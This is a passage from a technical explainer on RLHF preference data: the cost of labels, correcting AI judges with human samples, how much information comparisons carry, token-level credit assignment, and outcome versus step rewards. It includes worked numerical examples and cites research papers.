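At $3.60 per comparison, having people label 100,000 long comparisons would cost $360,000 in wages, while having them label only 6% would cost about $22,000. The real savings could be smaller because the process needs several rounds of training and people label the harder pairs, which probably take longer.

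The experiment also made the task easier than it would be in practice. The human labels came from the existing datasets, not from new annotators, and the researchers had already used a reward model to reverse many of them. Labels cleaned in this way are probably easier for another reward model to predict.

Part of the saving may also come from sampling rather than from the AI labels. The researchers ran the process on a random quarter of each dataset, so 6% of the full dataset was about 24% of the sample. A developer using only human labels could also pay people to label a quarter of the data and have a reward model label the rest. Comparing the process with that cheaper plan would show more clearly what the AI labels add.

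### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

Xia and colleagues use human labels to measure the AI judge's bias and subtract it from the judge's results. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer response in 70% of a large dataset. In a random sample of the same data, the judge also picks the longer response 70% of the time, but people pick it only 55% of the time. The judge's bias is then 15 percentage points, and the best estimate of how often people would pick the longer response across the whole dataset is 70 − 15 = 55%.

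Their method applies the same subtraction to the DPO loss:

corrected loss = average loss on all AI labels − average over the human sample of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

Every pair in the human sample therefore needs both a human label and an AI label. If the two always match, the second term is zero and the developer trains on the AI labels unchanged. If they differ mostly on long responses, the correction mostly affects how the policy treats length. When the responses in the human sample came from a different model than those in the larger dataset, the method also gives more weight to the ones that resemble the larger dataset.

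AI labels make the human sample more useful, and the more often the AI judge agrees with people, the fewer human labels a developer needs to correct it. In the theoretical bound, the error from having only n human labels scales with √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people. If ν is 20%, 1,000 human labels give roughly the same error as 5,000 would without the AI labels.

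In most of their tests, Xia and colleagues simulated the AI judge by reversing 40% of the labels at random. They then restored the original labels for 20% of the pairs. In one other test, a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, acted as the judge, and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, supplied the "human" labels. The table shows win rates at the lowest sampling temperature they tested, where a model's output varies least.

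| Test | Both kinds of label mixed, no correction | Corrected | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random errors | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random errors | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, errors by a small model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

When the label errors were random, the correction recovered about 90% of the difference between the mixed labels and the true ones on summaries and dialogue, and 77% in a test on film reviews. When the errors came from a real model, it recovered about 60%. That figure is probably the better guide, because real judges don't make mistakes at random, though no person took part in that test. A related method that doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model gained less. In a test with a judge that agreed with the stand-in for people on 78% of pairs, it raised the win rate on summaries from 77.6% to 79.0%. With all true labels, the win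 rate was 84.3%.

Labelling 20% of 100,000 pairs at $3.60 each would cost $72,000 in wages, more than three times as much as labelling RLTHF's 6%. But the 20% sample represents the whole dataset, so the developer can use it to estimate how often the judge is right. RLTHF selects unusual pairs, which can't be used directly for that estimate.

### How much human judgement is still needed

One view is that AI labels are good enough for most pairs. In TaP, they agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, at a small fraction of the price. On clear-cut comparisons, paying three people to confirm a model's label adds little.

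The opposing view is that only human judgements can show whether AI labels still follow human judgement. The agreement rates that support the first view were themselves measured by having people label the same pairs as the AI. A judge that matches three Chinese doctoral students on general questions may not match nurses on questions about patients, and it may do worse once the model being trained learns a new style. Agreement between AI judges can't show whether they still match people, and RLTHF's reward models hardly improved without human input.

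These views conflict less than they seem to, because checking a judge takes far fewer labels than training a model. A developer needs roughly 680 randomly chosen pairs to estimate an agreement rate of about 80% to within 3 percentage points. Collecting three judgements of each pair costs about $7,400 in wages at $31 an hour. Separate checks for ten kinds of prompt would cost about $74,000, far less than Lambert's example of a smaller contract. The developer has to repeat the checks when the judge or the policy changes, because an old result is weak evidence about new responses.

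Cheap human labels are not enough for every check. If annotators and the AI judge both favour confident falsehoods, they will agree, and correcting the judge towards the annotators won't remove the error. For medical or legal answers, experts with time to consult the sources need to label the sample. At $111 an hour and 419 seconds per judgement, the same 680 pairs would cost about $26,000 in wages, or more if checking the sources takes longer.

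## What does a label on a whole response leave out?

A whole-response label records a single choice between two texts, and information theory limits how much a developer can learn from it. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. A comparison therefore carries at most 1 bit, and less if the annotator makes mistakes. If the annotator is right with probability a, the most that the label can reveal about which response is better is:

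information = 1 − H(a), where H(a) = −a log₂(a) − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

H is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty that the mistakes leave. An accuracy of 0.84, equivalent to 73% agreement between annotators, gives 0.37 bits. An accuracy of 0.755, equivalent to the 63% agreement in Bai and colleagues' study, gives 0.20 bits. Labels on predictable pairs add even less. If the developer is 95% sure which response is better, a label from an annotator with 84% accuracy adds 0.08 bits on average.

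Stiennon and colleagues used 64,832 comparisons. At 0.37 bits each, these carry about 24,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes, which is about the size of a 500-word plain text file. That little information can still be enough to change how a model writes, because the model already writes fluently and only has to learn which kind of writing people want. Ziegler and colleagues changed GPT-2's style with 5,000 choices among four continuations, which carry at most 2 bits each.

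Rankings carry more. K responses have K! possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most log₂(K!) bits.

| Responses ranked | Most bits in the ranking | Bits per pair | Bits per response read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.76 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 18.5 | 0.51 | 2.1 |

A ranking of nine responses carries only about half a bit of information per pair, because many of its 36 pairwise preferences follow from others. By the same calculation, guaranteeing an exact ranking of nine responses takes at least 19 separate comparisons. *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) uses this argument from sorting algorithms to show that the number of comparisons needed to rank K responses exactly grows roughly as K log K.

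Annotators spend most of their time reading, and each comparison yields little information. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a paper on robots, similarly criticizes asking people to watch two clips for "at most 1 bit of information". Its method instead shows people one clip and asks them to comment on it in words.

### Strength, reasons and qualities

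Some of the missing information is collected but discarded before training. Annotators may give graded answers, or several may vote, but Lambert says almost everyone reduces the results to "chosen" and "rejected". *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes how a threshold turns an estimated 70% chance that one response is better into a win, which is the same label a 99% chance would get.

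Under the Bradley-Terry model, a developer could infer how strongly people prefer one response to another from how often they choose it. But most pairs get only one judgement, so a reward model has to estimate this frequency from similar pairs. Careless annotators with a strong preference can also choose a response about as often as careful annotators with a weak one.

The label also omits the reason for the choice and the qualities the annotator traded off. Suppose response A is 2 points more accurate than B but 1 point less clear, and the annotator picks A. If the annotator's overall judgement is a weighted sum of the two qualities, the choice shows only that clarity counts for less than twice as much as accuracy. Accuracy might matter ten times as much as clarity, or slightly less than clarity. Comparing pairs that differ by other amounts in accuracy and clarity would narrow the range.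 If the more accurate response in every pair is also the clearer one, the comparisons can't show how much each quality counts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that the choice of pairs determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

Besides choices, a dataset can contain ratings, critiques and annotations for individual rules, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook. Lambert also mentions labels on particular tokens or stretches of text, but notes that such feedback is harder to collect and that developers don't use it much.

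### Four sentences and one label

The label also doesn't show which parts of the response are good or bad. Suppose a user asks why the Moon always shows the same face to the Earth. The table lists how many points each sentence is worth in two hypothetical responses, and each response's score is the sum of its points.

| | Response A | Worth | Response B | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Moon takes as long to turn once on its axis as to orbit the Earth once. | +2 | The Moon is tidally locked to the Earth. | +1 |
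| 2 | The Earth's gravity slowed its spin until the two times matched. | +1 | People have wondered about this for centuries. | 0 |
| 3 | The far side is therefore always dark. | −2 | The Moon is the Earth's only natural satellite. | 0 |
| 4 | Many other moons also keep one face towards their planet. | +1 | I hope this helps. | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | | 1 |

A's third sentence is false, since the far side gets as much sunlight as the near side. A still scores one point more than B, so annotators choose it 73% of the time. Without the false sentence, A would score 4 and annotators would choose it 95% of the time. An annotator who notices the mistake and counts it against A may still choose A, and the label would then be the same as if the mistake weren't there.

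A choice between two responses carries at most 1 bit of information, however long they are. Marking the worst of the four sentences in response A would carry up to 2 bits, and marking each sentence as good, neutral or bad would carry up to 6.3. For a response of 20 sentences, these figures are 4.3 and 31.7 bits.

DPO shows what happens to the false sentence in training. For one comparison, Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient of the loss as:

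gradient = −β × w × [∇ log π(chosen|x) − ∇ log π(rejected|x)]

Here w is the probability that the policy's implied scores currently give to the wrong order. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each term in the brackets splits into one term per token:

∇ log π(y|x) = Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The factor β × w stands outside both sums, so every token gets a weight of the same size. At the start of training, the policy is the same as the starting model, so w is 0.5. If β is 0.1, each token in the chosen response gets a weight of 0.05 and each token in the rejected response gets −0.05. When the implied gap reaches 1 point in favour of the chosen response, the weights shrink to 0.027 and −0.027. If the annotator chose A, training pushes up the probability of A's false claim that the far side is always dark with the same weight as its correct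 explanation, and pushes down the probability of B's correct statement about tidal locking.

Tokens with equal weights can still change by different amounts, because the push on a token's own logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability, is also proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. With a weight of 0.05, a token with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.0005, while one with probability 0.2 gets 0.04, 80 times as much. Surprising words therefore get larger pushes, whether they are true or false. Where two responses begin with the same words, as A and B do with "The Moon", the terms for those words cancel and they get no push.

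Other comparisons can correct the mistake. If an annotator compares A with a copy that lacks the false sentence, the copy scores 4 to A's 2 and wins 88% of the time. Training then usually makes the false sentence less likely, while the effects of the first two sentences cancel because they are identical in both responses. But two responses sampled separately from a model rarely differ in only one sentence.

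### Token rewards that fit the labels equally well

A developer might hope that enough comparisons would eventually show what each token is worth. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which every token has its own reward:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(Σ rewards of A's tokens − Σ rewards of B's tokens)

Only the two sums affect the probability. Many different sets of token rewards give the same sums, and one way to construct them is potential-based shaping. Let s be the text so far, including the prompt, and let t be the next token. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that gives a number to every unfinished text and zero to every finished response. The shaped reward is:

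r′(s, t) = r(s, t) + Φ(s followed by t) − Φ(s)

When these rewards are added up over a response, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and disappears. What remains is:

Σ r′ = Σ r − Φ(prompt)

Both responses have the same prompt, so shaping the rewards doesn't change the gap between their scores. This is true of every pair of complete responses, so nobody could distinguish the shaped rewards from the original ones, even with unlimited comparisons.

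The table applies three potentials to the Moon example, treating each sentence as one step.

| Sentence of A | Original worth | All at the end | False sentence favoured | Shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 (false) | −2 | 0 | +2 | −4 |
| 4 | +1 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Total for A | 2 | 2 | 2 | −6 |
| Total for B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −7 |
| Gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

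All four columns give A a 0.73 chance of winning. In the column that favours the false sentence, the potential is −3 after A's first sentence, −4 after the second and 0 after the third. The third sentence therefore gets −2 + 0 + 4 = +2, the highest reward in the response.

The column with everything at the end resembles ordinary RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the reward model in RLHF usually produces its score at the final token.

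For the last column, suppose that the best possible sentence is always worth 2 points. The best total still available is then 8 before the first sentence, and 6, 4, 2 and 0 after each sentence in turn. With these values as the potential, each reward is the optimal advantage, which measures how far a sentence fell short of the best choice at that point. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) show that the token rewards implied by DPO take this form, with the best available total adjusted for the penalty. DPO therefore selects one of the many sets of rewards that fit the labels, even though the labels don't favour it over the others.

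### What the missing location costs

The ambiguity does not change the best possible policy. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that rewards related by potential-based shaping have the same optimal policy, as Rafailov and colleagues recount. Shaping changes the total for every complete response to a prompt by the same amount, so the best response stays the best. If a policy earns extra reward for A's false sentence, that extra is offset by lower rewards for the first two sentences. If it wrote a true third sentence worth 1 point instead, its total would rise by 3 points under any of the four columns.

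Comparisons can therefore show how deleting or replacing the false sentence would change the total, but not how to divide the total among the tokens. Choosing between complete responses requires knowing only the change in the total.

The result depends on comparing complete responses to the same prompt. When annotators compare unfinished clips of equal length, adding a constant reward to every step changes both totals equally, so the labels can't reveal it, but it can change which behaviour is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward adds 2 points to every step, the agent gains 1 point per step and earns the most by never reaching the goal. When complete responses differ in length, the labels can reveal the constant.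 An extra 0.01 points per token would give a response of 400 tokens 3 points more than one of 100 tokens, and if annotators didn't favour longer responses, their choices would contradict this.

With unlimited data and perfect training, then, whole-response labels would be enough. In practice, one drawback is that the developer needs more comparisons. Suppose a certain kind of false sentence lowers a response's score by 2 points. If two responses are otherwise equally good, the one with the false sentence loses 88% of the time. If the two responses also differ in other ways, by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 points, it loses only 68% of the time. Learning about the false sentence then takes between four and five times as many comparisons, according to Chowdhury and colleagues' formula for the value of noisy labels.

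That calculation assumes that false sentences appear equally often in responses that are otherwise good and otherwise bad. If they appear mostly in long, detailed responses that win anyway, a reward model can fit the labels by raising the score for false sentences. It may then give a high score to a short response made up mostly of false sentences. The penalty on sustainability in Movva and colleagues' study arose in a similar way. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the reward model already predicts them well.

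Training the policy also takes longer when the reward comes only at the end of the response. Suppose each sentence's value varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An algorithm that sees only the total scores needs about 27 sampled responses to estimate one sentence's effect with a standard error of 0.5 points if there are three other sentences, and 171 if there are nineteen. These samples take computing time rather than annotators' time, and the number needed grows in proportion to the number of other sentences.

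Reward functions with the same optimal policy can differ in how fast an algorithm learns from them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, tested this in 100 small grid worlds, in which an agent moves from square to square. The agent learned fastest when its reward was the exact optimal advantage, slower with an approximation of it learned from 100,000 simulated preferences, and slowest with the original reward. With the advantage, each step's reward already shows whether the step was a good choice, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the outcome. A language model has far more possible actions than an agent on a grid, so the experiment doesn't show how large the difference would be for text.

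Errors in the learned rewards can also break the equivalence. In another 1,080 grid-world runs, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that took the highest-scoring action at each step with one that treated the scores as rewards to accumulate. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from the sign of the total reward around the best loop back to the same square. When that total was positive, the agent that accumulated rewards collected the most by repeating the loop forever.

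Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, raise the related worry that a small mistake early in a long response can affect everything that follows, even while the loss on whole responses keeps improving. They argue that a model should make the best choice after any possible beginning, and that training on a whole-response loss encourages this only indirectly. The ideal policy would make these choices anyway, but the argument matters for real models because developers train them for a limited time on a limited set of responses.

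### The sum of the parts or the quality of the choices

So far the examples have assumed that people judge a response by adding up its parts. Researchers call this the partial return model, after the total reward collected within a clip or response. In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how good the choices were, which they measure by regret:

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)]

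V is the best total obtainable from a given point onwards. Regret is zero if every choice was the best available, and the model predicts that people tend to prefer the clip with less regret. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between partial return and regret with two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape loses points and the crash hasn't happened yet. It also has the higher regret, and most people would presumably prefer the second.

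To see which model describes people better, the researchers taught participants the rules of a game in which a delivery van gains or loses money on a grid. Fifty people passed the checks and gave 1,812 preferences between short clips. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. The regret model still left much of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

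The two models make identical predictions for complete responses to the same prompt. V(start) is the same for both responses and V(end) is zero, so the difference in regret equals the difference in total reward. In the Moon example, A has a regret of 6 and B has a regret of 7, so the gap is still 1 point.

When a reply is one step in a longer conversation, the reply that is better on its own may not be the one that leads to the better outcome, and a label doesn't show which of these the annotator judged. Suppose someone asks for help with an essay without giving the topic. One reply asks what the essay is about, which is worth 0 points in itself but makes a later answer worth 4 points possible. Another gives general advice worth 1 point, after which the rest of the conversation can add at most 2. An annotator who judges only the reply itself prefers the general advice with probability 0.73,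 while one who considers where the conversation can go prefers the question with the same probability.

This affects how developers should interpret a reward model's score. Standard training treats each reply as a separate task and ignores later turns. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that this looks unjustified if the score is a reward, since rewards are supposed to accumulate over a conversation. If annotators judge by regret, the score estimates the optimal advantage, which already takes later turns into account, so choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is the right policy. The training code is the same under both interpretations. But the argument relies on annotators being able to foresee how a conversation could go, and the evidence that people judge by regret comes from the van game rather than from text.

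Two other accounts assume less about what the annotator knows. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that people add the reward so far to what they believe the final position is worth, and that this belief may be wrong. *SP3O* (2026) assumes that people can tell how the policy they are watching is likely to continue, but doesn't require them to know how a perfect policy would.

Luck can also make a label based on outcomes differ from one based on decisions. Suppose one AI agent deletes old files without a backup and happens to lose nothing, while another takes longer because it makes a backup first. Someone judging the outcomes may prefer the first agent because it was faster, even though it made the worse decision.

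Developers can influence which standard people apply. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained participants in a delivery game to judge by either partial return or regret. Participants' choices moved towards the standard they had learned. When they then judged a different game, only training in partial return still had an effect. Those trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating. Changing only the wording of the question moved choices towards the intended standard for some combinations of standard and game but not for others.

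## Can a model work out which part mattered from whole-response labels?

Suppose annotators compare thousands of answers about astronomy, and some contain the false claim that the far side of the Moon is always dark. The answers with this claim vary in length and in how good their explanations are. If they lose more often than similar answers without the claim, a model can learn that the claim is a fault even though nobody marked it. Movva and colleagues' regression used the same principle to find which features annotators liked and disliked.

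How many comparisons this takes depends on how common the fault is and how much else differs between the responses. In the table, a fault lowers a response's score by 2 points, and the value of each of the other sentences varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A faulty response loses to one without the fault 69% of the time when responses have four sentences, but only 58% of the time when they have 20. The table gives the number of comparisons needed before the faulty responses' losing rate is two standard errors above 50%.

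| Responses with the fault | Four sentences | Twenty sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 790 |
| 1% | 1,400 | 7,200 |
| 0.1% | 14,000 | 71,000 |

The largest of these figures is larger than Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. A reward model that also learns the value of the other sentences could need fewer comparisons. But a model checks for thousands of possible faults at once, and about one harmless feature in 20 would differ from 50% by this much by chance.

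A fault is harder to find when it usually appears alongside something good, as when detailed answers contain invented statistics. The number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the fault and the good feature. This factor is about 5 for a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 for 0.99. If the invented statistics and the detail always appear together, no number of comparisons can separate their effects.

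### Reading credit from DPO

DPO provides a score for each token without any extra training. The developer runs the trained policy π and the starting model π₀ on the same response and calculates, at each token:

token reward = β log[π(token | text so far) / π₀(token | text so far)]

If β is 0.1 and training has lowered a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.02, its reward is −0.16. Many other sets of token rewards fit the labels equally well, so the accuracy of this set has to be tested.

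In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a model trained on whole-summary preferences could locate errors planted in summaries of Reddit posts. They used Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO. In one post, someone who had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed the summary to say that the offer was $250,000 for a management job, then coloured each token by its reward. The wrong salary and job level stood out, while the rewards of the other tokens changed little.

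The paper describes this as a qualitative result and calls for larger studies. The planted errors were blatant, and a few coloured examples can't show how often the method would miss an error or flag a correct statement.

A negative token reward doesn't by itself indicate a fault. Suppose the starting model gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. With β at 0.1, the rewards are +0.047 and −0.092, so the average reward of a word chosen by the starting model is −0.022. Rafailov and colleagues show that this average is negative wherever training has changed the probabilities. Developers often tune the starting model on the preferred responses before using DPO, in which case even those responses should get negative rewards on average. A developer therefore has to compare a token's reward with those of the alternatives at the same point,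 rather than with zero.

The researchers also used the trained policy's probabilities to search for better summaries, keeping several partial summaries and extending the most probable ones. Keeping five raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 test prompts. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. The token scores evidently contain useful information, but a search can exploit errors in them, just as a policy can exploit errors in a reward model.

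### Spreading and weighting a score

Another approach divides a reward model's single score among the tokens of the response. *Dense Reward for Free* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this using the reward model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Each token's share of the score is proportional to the attention it received. The shares add up to the original score for every complete response, so the best policy stays the same.

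This method assumes that the tokens the reward model attended to most were responsible for the score. In the earlier example about the Moon, response A scored 2 points despite its false third sentence. If its four sentences got 20%, 20%, 40% and 20% of the attention, their rewards would be 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. The false sentence would get the largest reward, and it couldn't get a negative one, because attention weights can't be negative and the total score is positive. This would encourage the model to repeat the error, though training on other responses could still correct it.

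In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of methods that divide a fixed total reward among tokens. To reach the total, a model may give high rewards to neutral words such as "and" or "the", which dilutes the signal from the few words that mattered.

Their own method estimates importance without a reward model:

1. Prompt a language model to be helpful and accurate, and record the probability it gives each token of an existing response.
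2. Do the same with a prompt that asks for a less helpful answer with critical information missing.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two log-probabilities as the token's importance, and rescale it to between 0 and 1.
4. Set the reward to zero if the importance is below a threshold. Otherwise, make it positive if annotators preferred the response and negative if they didn't.

For example, suppose the differences for four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.2. Dividing by their average of 0.5 and applying the hyperbolic tangent gives 0.20, 0.38, 0.995 and 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, only the third token gets a reward.

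Using the absolute difference solves the problem with neutral words but not the one with false sentences, because it shows that a token distinguishes good behaviour from bad but not which of the two it belongs to. If the third token is "always" in the false claim about the Moon's far side, and annotators preferred the response anyway, the token's reward is +0.995.

TIS-DPO (token-level importance-sampling DPO) instead changes the DPO loss, multiplying each token's log-probability ratio by an estimate of that token's importance. *CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to short stretches of text so that a small model can learn from a larger one that splits text into tokens differently.

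The weights come from imagining an ideal dataset in which the expected reward of the next stretch of text is the same at every point. Suppose two continuations are equally common in the real data and have rewards of 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. If the ideal average is 0.8, the better continuation should make up 80% of the ideal data, so it gets a weight of 1.6 and the other gets 0.4. In general, the weight is an exponential function of the reward.

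Calculating the weights therefore requires a reward for each stretch of the response, which the labels don't supply. CTPD takes its weights from the larger model, so the result depends on that model's estimate of which parts matter. The supporting theory also assumes that the rewards of different stretches are independent, but in a real response one false claim can make the sentences after it wrong too.

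### A preference at every token

Nguyen and colleagues argue in *TokenRatio* that TIS-DPO and a similar method, TDPO, are not really token-level, because both still apply the Bradley-Terry model to complete responses and only change how they distribute the result among tokens.

Their method, token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), assumes a separate preference at each position:

P(chosen response's token is preferred) = logistic(S(chosen) − S(rejected))

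S is the score of the next token given everything before it. In one version, TBPO-Q, it is the expected total reward if the starting model writes the rest of the response. In the other, TBPO-A, it is how much better the token is than the starting model's average choice. Because the two tokens follow different beginnings, the loss includes a correction that gives the next token less credit if the chosen response is already ahead. TBPO-Q estimates the correction with a small additional network, and TBPO-A estimates it from the KL divergence between the two models.

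The annotator still supplies only one label, and TBPO makes a strong assumption by applying it at every position. If the annotator prefers response A about the Moon, TBPO treats A's third sentence as better than B's, even though A's is false and B's is true. The correction can change the size of the update but not its direction, because the loss always falls when the chosen response's token becomes more likely. As in ordinary DPO, other comparisons would have to undo the mistake.

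Nguyen and colleagues reply that they compare progressively longer beginnings of responses rather than isolated tokens. Their formula for the probability that one beginning is better multiplies the probabilities at each position. But if two responses are equally good at both of two positions, the formula gives each a 25% chance of being better, and these add up to 50% instead of 100%. The product is closer to the probability that a response is better at every position than to the probability that it is better overall, and a response can be better overall without being better at every position.

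The loss also stops at the end of the shorter response. When comparing the 356-word and 53-word answers about a gold or silver necklace, it would leave out most of the longer one, including any mistake near the end.

### Step scores from final answers

For mathematical problems, a developer can often check the final answer but has no labels for the steps. The developer can estimate a step's quality by having a model finish the solution several times from the end of that step and counting how often it gets the right answer. If eight of ten attempts succeed from the end of step 2 but only one succeeds from the end of step 3, then step 3 is probably wrong. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains a model on these percentages instead of the 0 or 1 that a human would assign to each step.

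*AutoPSV* (2024) avoids the repeated attempts. It trains a model on final outcomes to estimate, after each step, the chance that a solution will end correctly, then looks for a sharp relative fall in that estimate. If the estimates are 0.80, 0.82, 0.35 and 0.30, the 57% fall at step 3 marks the first error.

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use the same log-probability ratio as DPO. They train a model so that the sum of its ratios over a whole solution predicts whether the answer is right. A step's score is the sum of the ratios for its tokens. The method assumes that a sum of ratios can represent the outcome, and that training on totals gives sensible values for the parts.

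How a developer turns such estimates into rewards can affect the policy that training leads to. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) that rewarding each step by its advantage, the change it makes in the expected outcome, leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Rewarding each step by the expected outcome itself can lead to a worse policy. The table compares two solutions to a problem on which the model starts with a 50% chance of success.

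| | After step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.7 | −0.5 |
| Right answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

Adding up the chances of success at each step gives a higher score to the solution that looked promising until it failed. The correct solution always scores higher if we instead add up the changes in that chance from one step to the next, because the total is the final outcome minus the starting chance.

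Even a perfect estimate of this kind measures whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A model may make an error and still reach the right answer, either by correcting it two lines later or by making a second error that cancels it out. A correct step in a difficult proof can score badly if the model rarely finishes it.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines when outcome labels teach a model about steps at all. In its setting, a model reads a solution, writes out its thoughts and predicts whether the outcome is right, and only that prediction earns a reward. Let R be the solution, D the outcome, Y the correctness of each step and Z the model's thoughts, with H measuring uncertainty in bits. Standard information theory then gives:

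information in Z about the steps ≥ H(D|R) − H(D|Z, R) − H(D|Y, R)

The first term is how hard the outcome is to predict from the solution alone, the second is the uncertainty about the outcome left after the model's thoughts, and the third is the uncertainty left when every step's correctness is known. If these are 1, 0.3 and 0.1 bits, the thoughts must contain at least 0.6 bits of information about the steps. But if a shortcut, such as the format of the answer, reduces the first term to 0.4 bits, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

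Knowing that at least one of ten steps is wrong gives a model some information about the steps, but not enough to identify which one to correct.

### When outcome labels are enough

Jia and colleagues also asked how many more labels a developer needs when each covers a whole sequence of steps. They proved that, for a fixed dataset, learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps, if the dataset covers the right situations. With a reward function fitted to n outcome labels, the error in estimating a policy's value is at most of the order:

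H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidate reward functions) / n)

H is the number of steps. C measures coverage, which is how much more often the policy makes a given choice in a given situation than the policy that produced the data did. If C doubles, the developer needs twice as many labels.

The proof makes the opening idea of this section precise. Suppose a learned reward function scores one step 1 point too high and the next step 1 point too low. If the two steps always occur together, the errors cancel and the mistake can't be detected from the totals. But if many different first steps lead to the same situation, the second step will appear after all of them, and the mistake can be detected because some totals will be wrong. Errors that cancel out everywhere can remain, but they don't affect the totals that the policy earns.

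Coverage of individual choices is a much weaker requirement than coverage of complete sequences. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and the situation depends only on the step number. If the choices in the data are random, a policy that always picks the better option makes each choice twice as often as the data do, so C is 2. It follows its complete sequence about a million (2²⁰) times as often. Earlier analyses of DPO used the ratio for complete sequences.

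This advantage mostly disappears for language models, because the situation before each token is all the text so far, and two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of choices then essentially reduces to coverage of complete responses. If training makes each token of a 100-token response 10% more likely, the response becomes about 14,000 times as likely, and C is at least that large. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is weak unless the policy stays close to the starting model.

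Grouping wordings by meaning might restore some of the advantage, since many wordings express the same thought and could count as one situation. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) argues that correctness should be judged by meaning, but concludes that when different wordings or choices lead to the same later meaning, the outcome may contain less information about which one the model chose. Merging situations makes the data cover more situations, but can also hide the effect of an early mistake.

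With preferences instead of scores, the error bound also includes a factor of V × e^(2V), where V is the range of possible total rewards. This factor is about 109 if V is 2 and 110,000 if V is 5. Jia and colleagues attribute the exponential growth to the Bradley-Terry model, in which a label gives little information about the size of the reward gap when one response is almost certain to win.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much data outcome labels require. To reach a given accuracy from a fixed dataset, a developer needs on the order of H⁴ sequences, where H is the number of steps in each sequence. The known lower limit with step rewards is of order H³. The extra factor of H remains even in a simple chain with two options per step, so it comes from combining the rewards into one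 label. Preferences between sequences require the same amount of data to leading order.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant that takes 12 steps of legal reasoning. Labelling every step takes 12 judgements per case, while labelling only the verdict takes one. If verdict labels require 12 times as many cases, both plans need about the same number of judgements, but labelling verdicts involves reading 12 times as much text.

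These results assume that the total is the sum of the steps' rewards. Ren and Xie also consider tasks in which one wrong step makes the result worthless, as in a proof. In their worst case, any method needs at least 2^(H − 2) labelled sequences of H steps to come reasonably close to the best policy, which is about 262,000 for 20 steps and 268 million for 30. Almost every sequence in the data fails, and a failure gets the same label whether one step was wrong or ten. A model that already gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 36% of 20-step solutions, so the problem is worst for tasks the model can hardly do yet.

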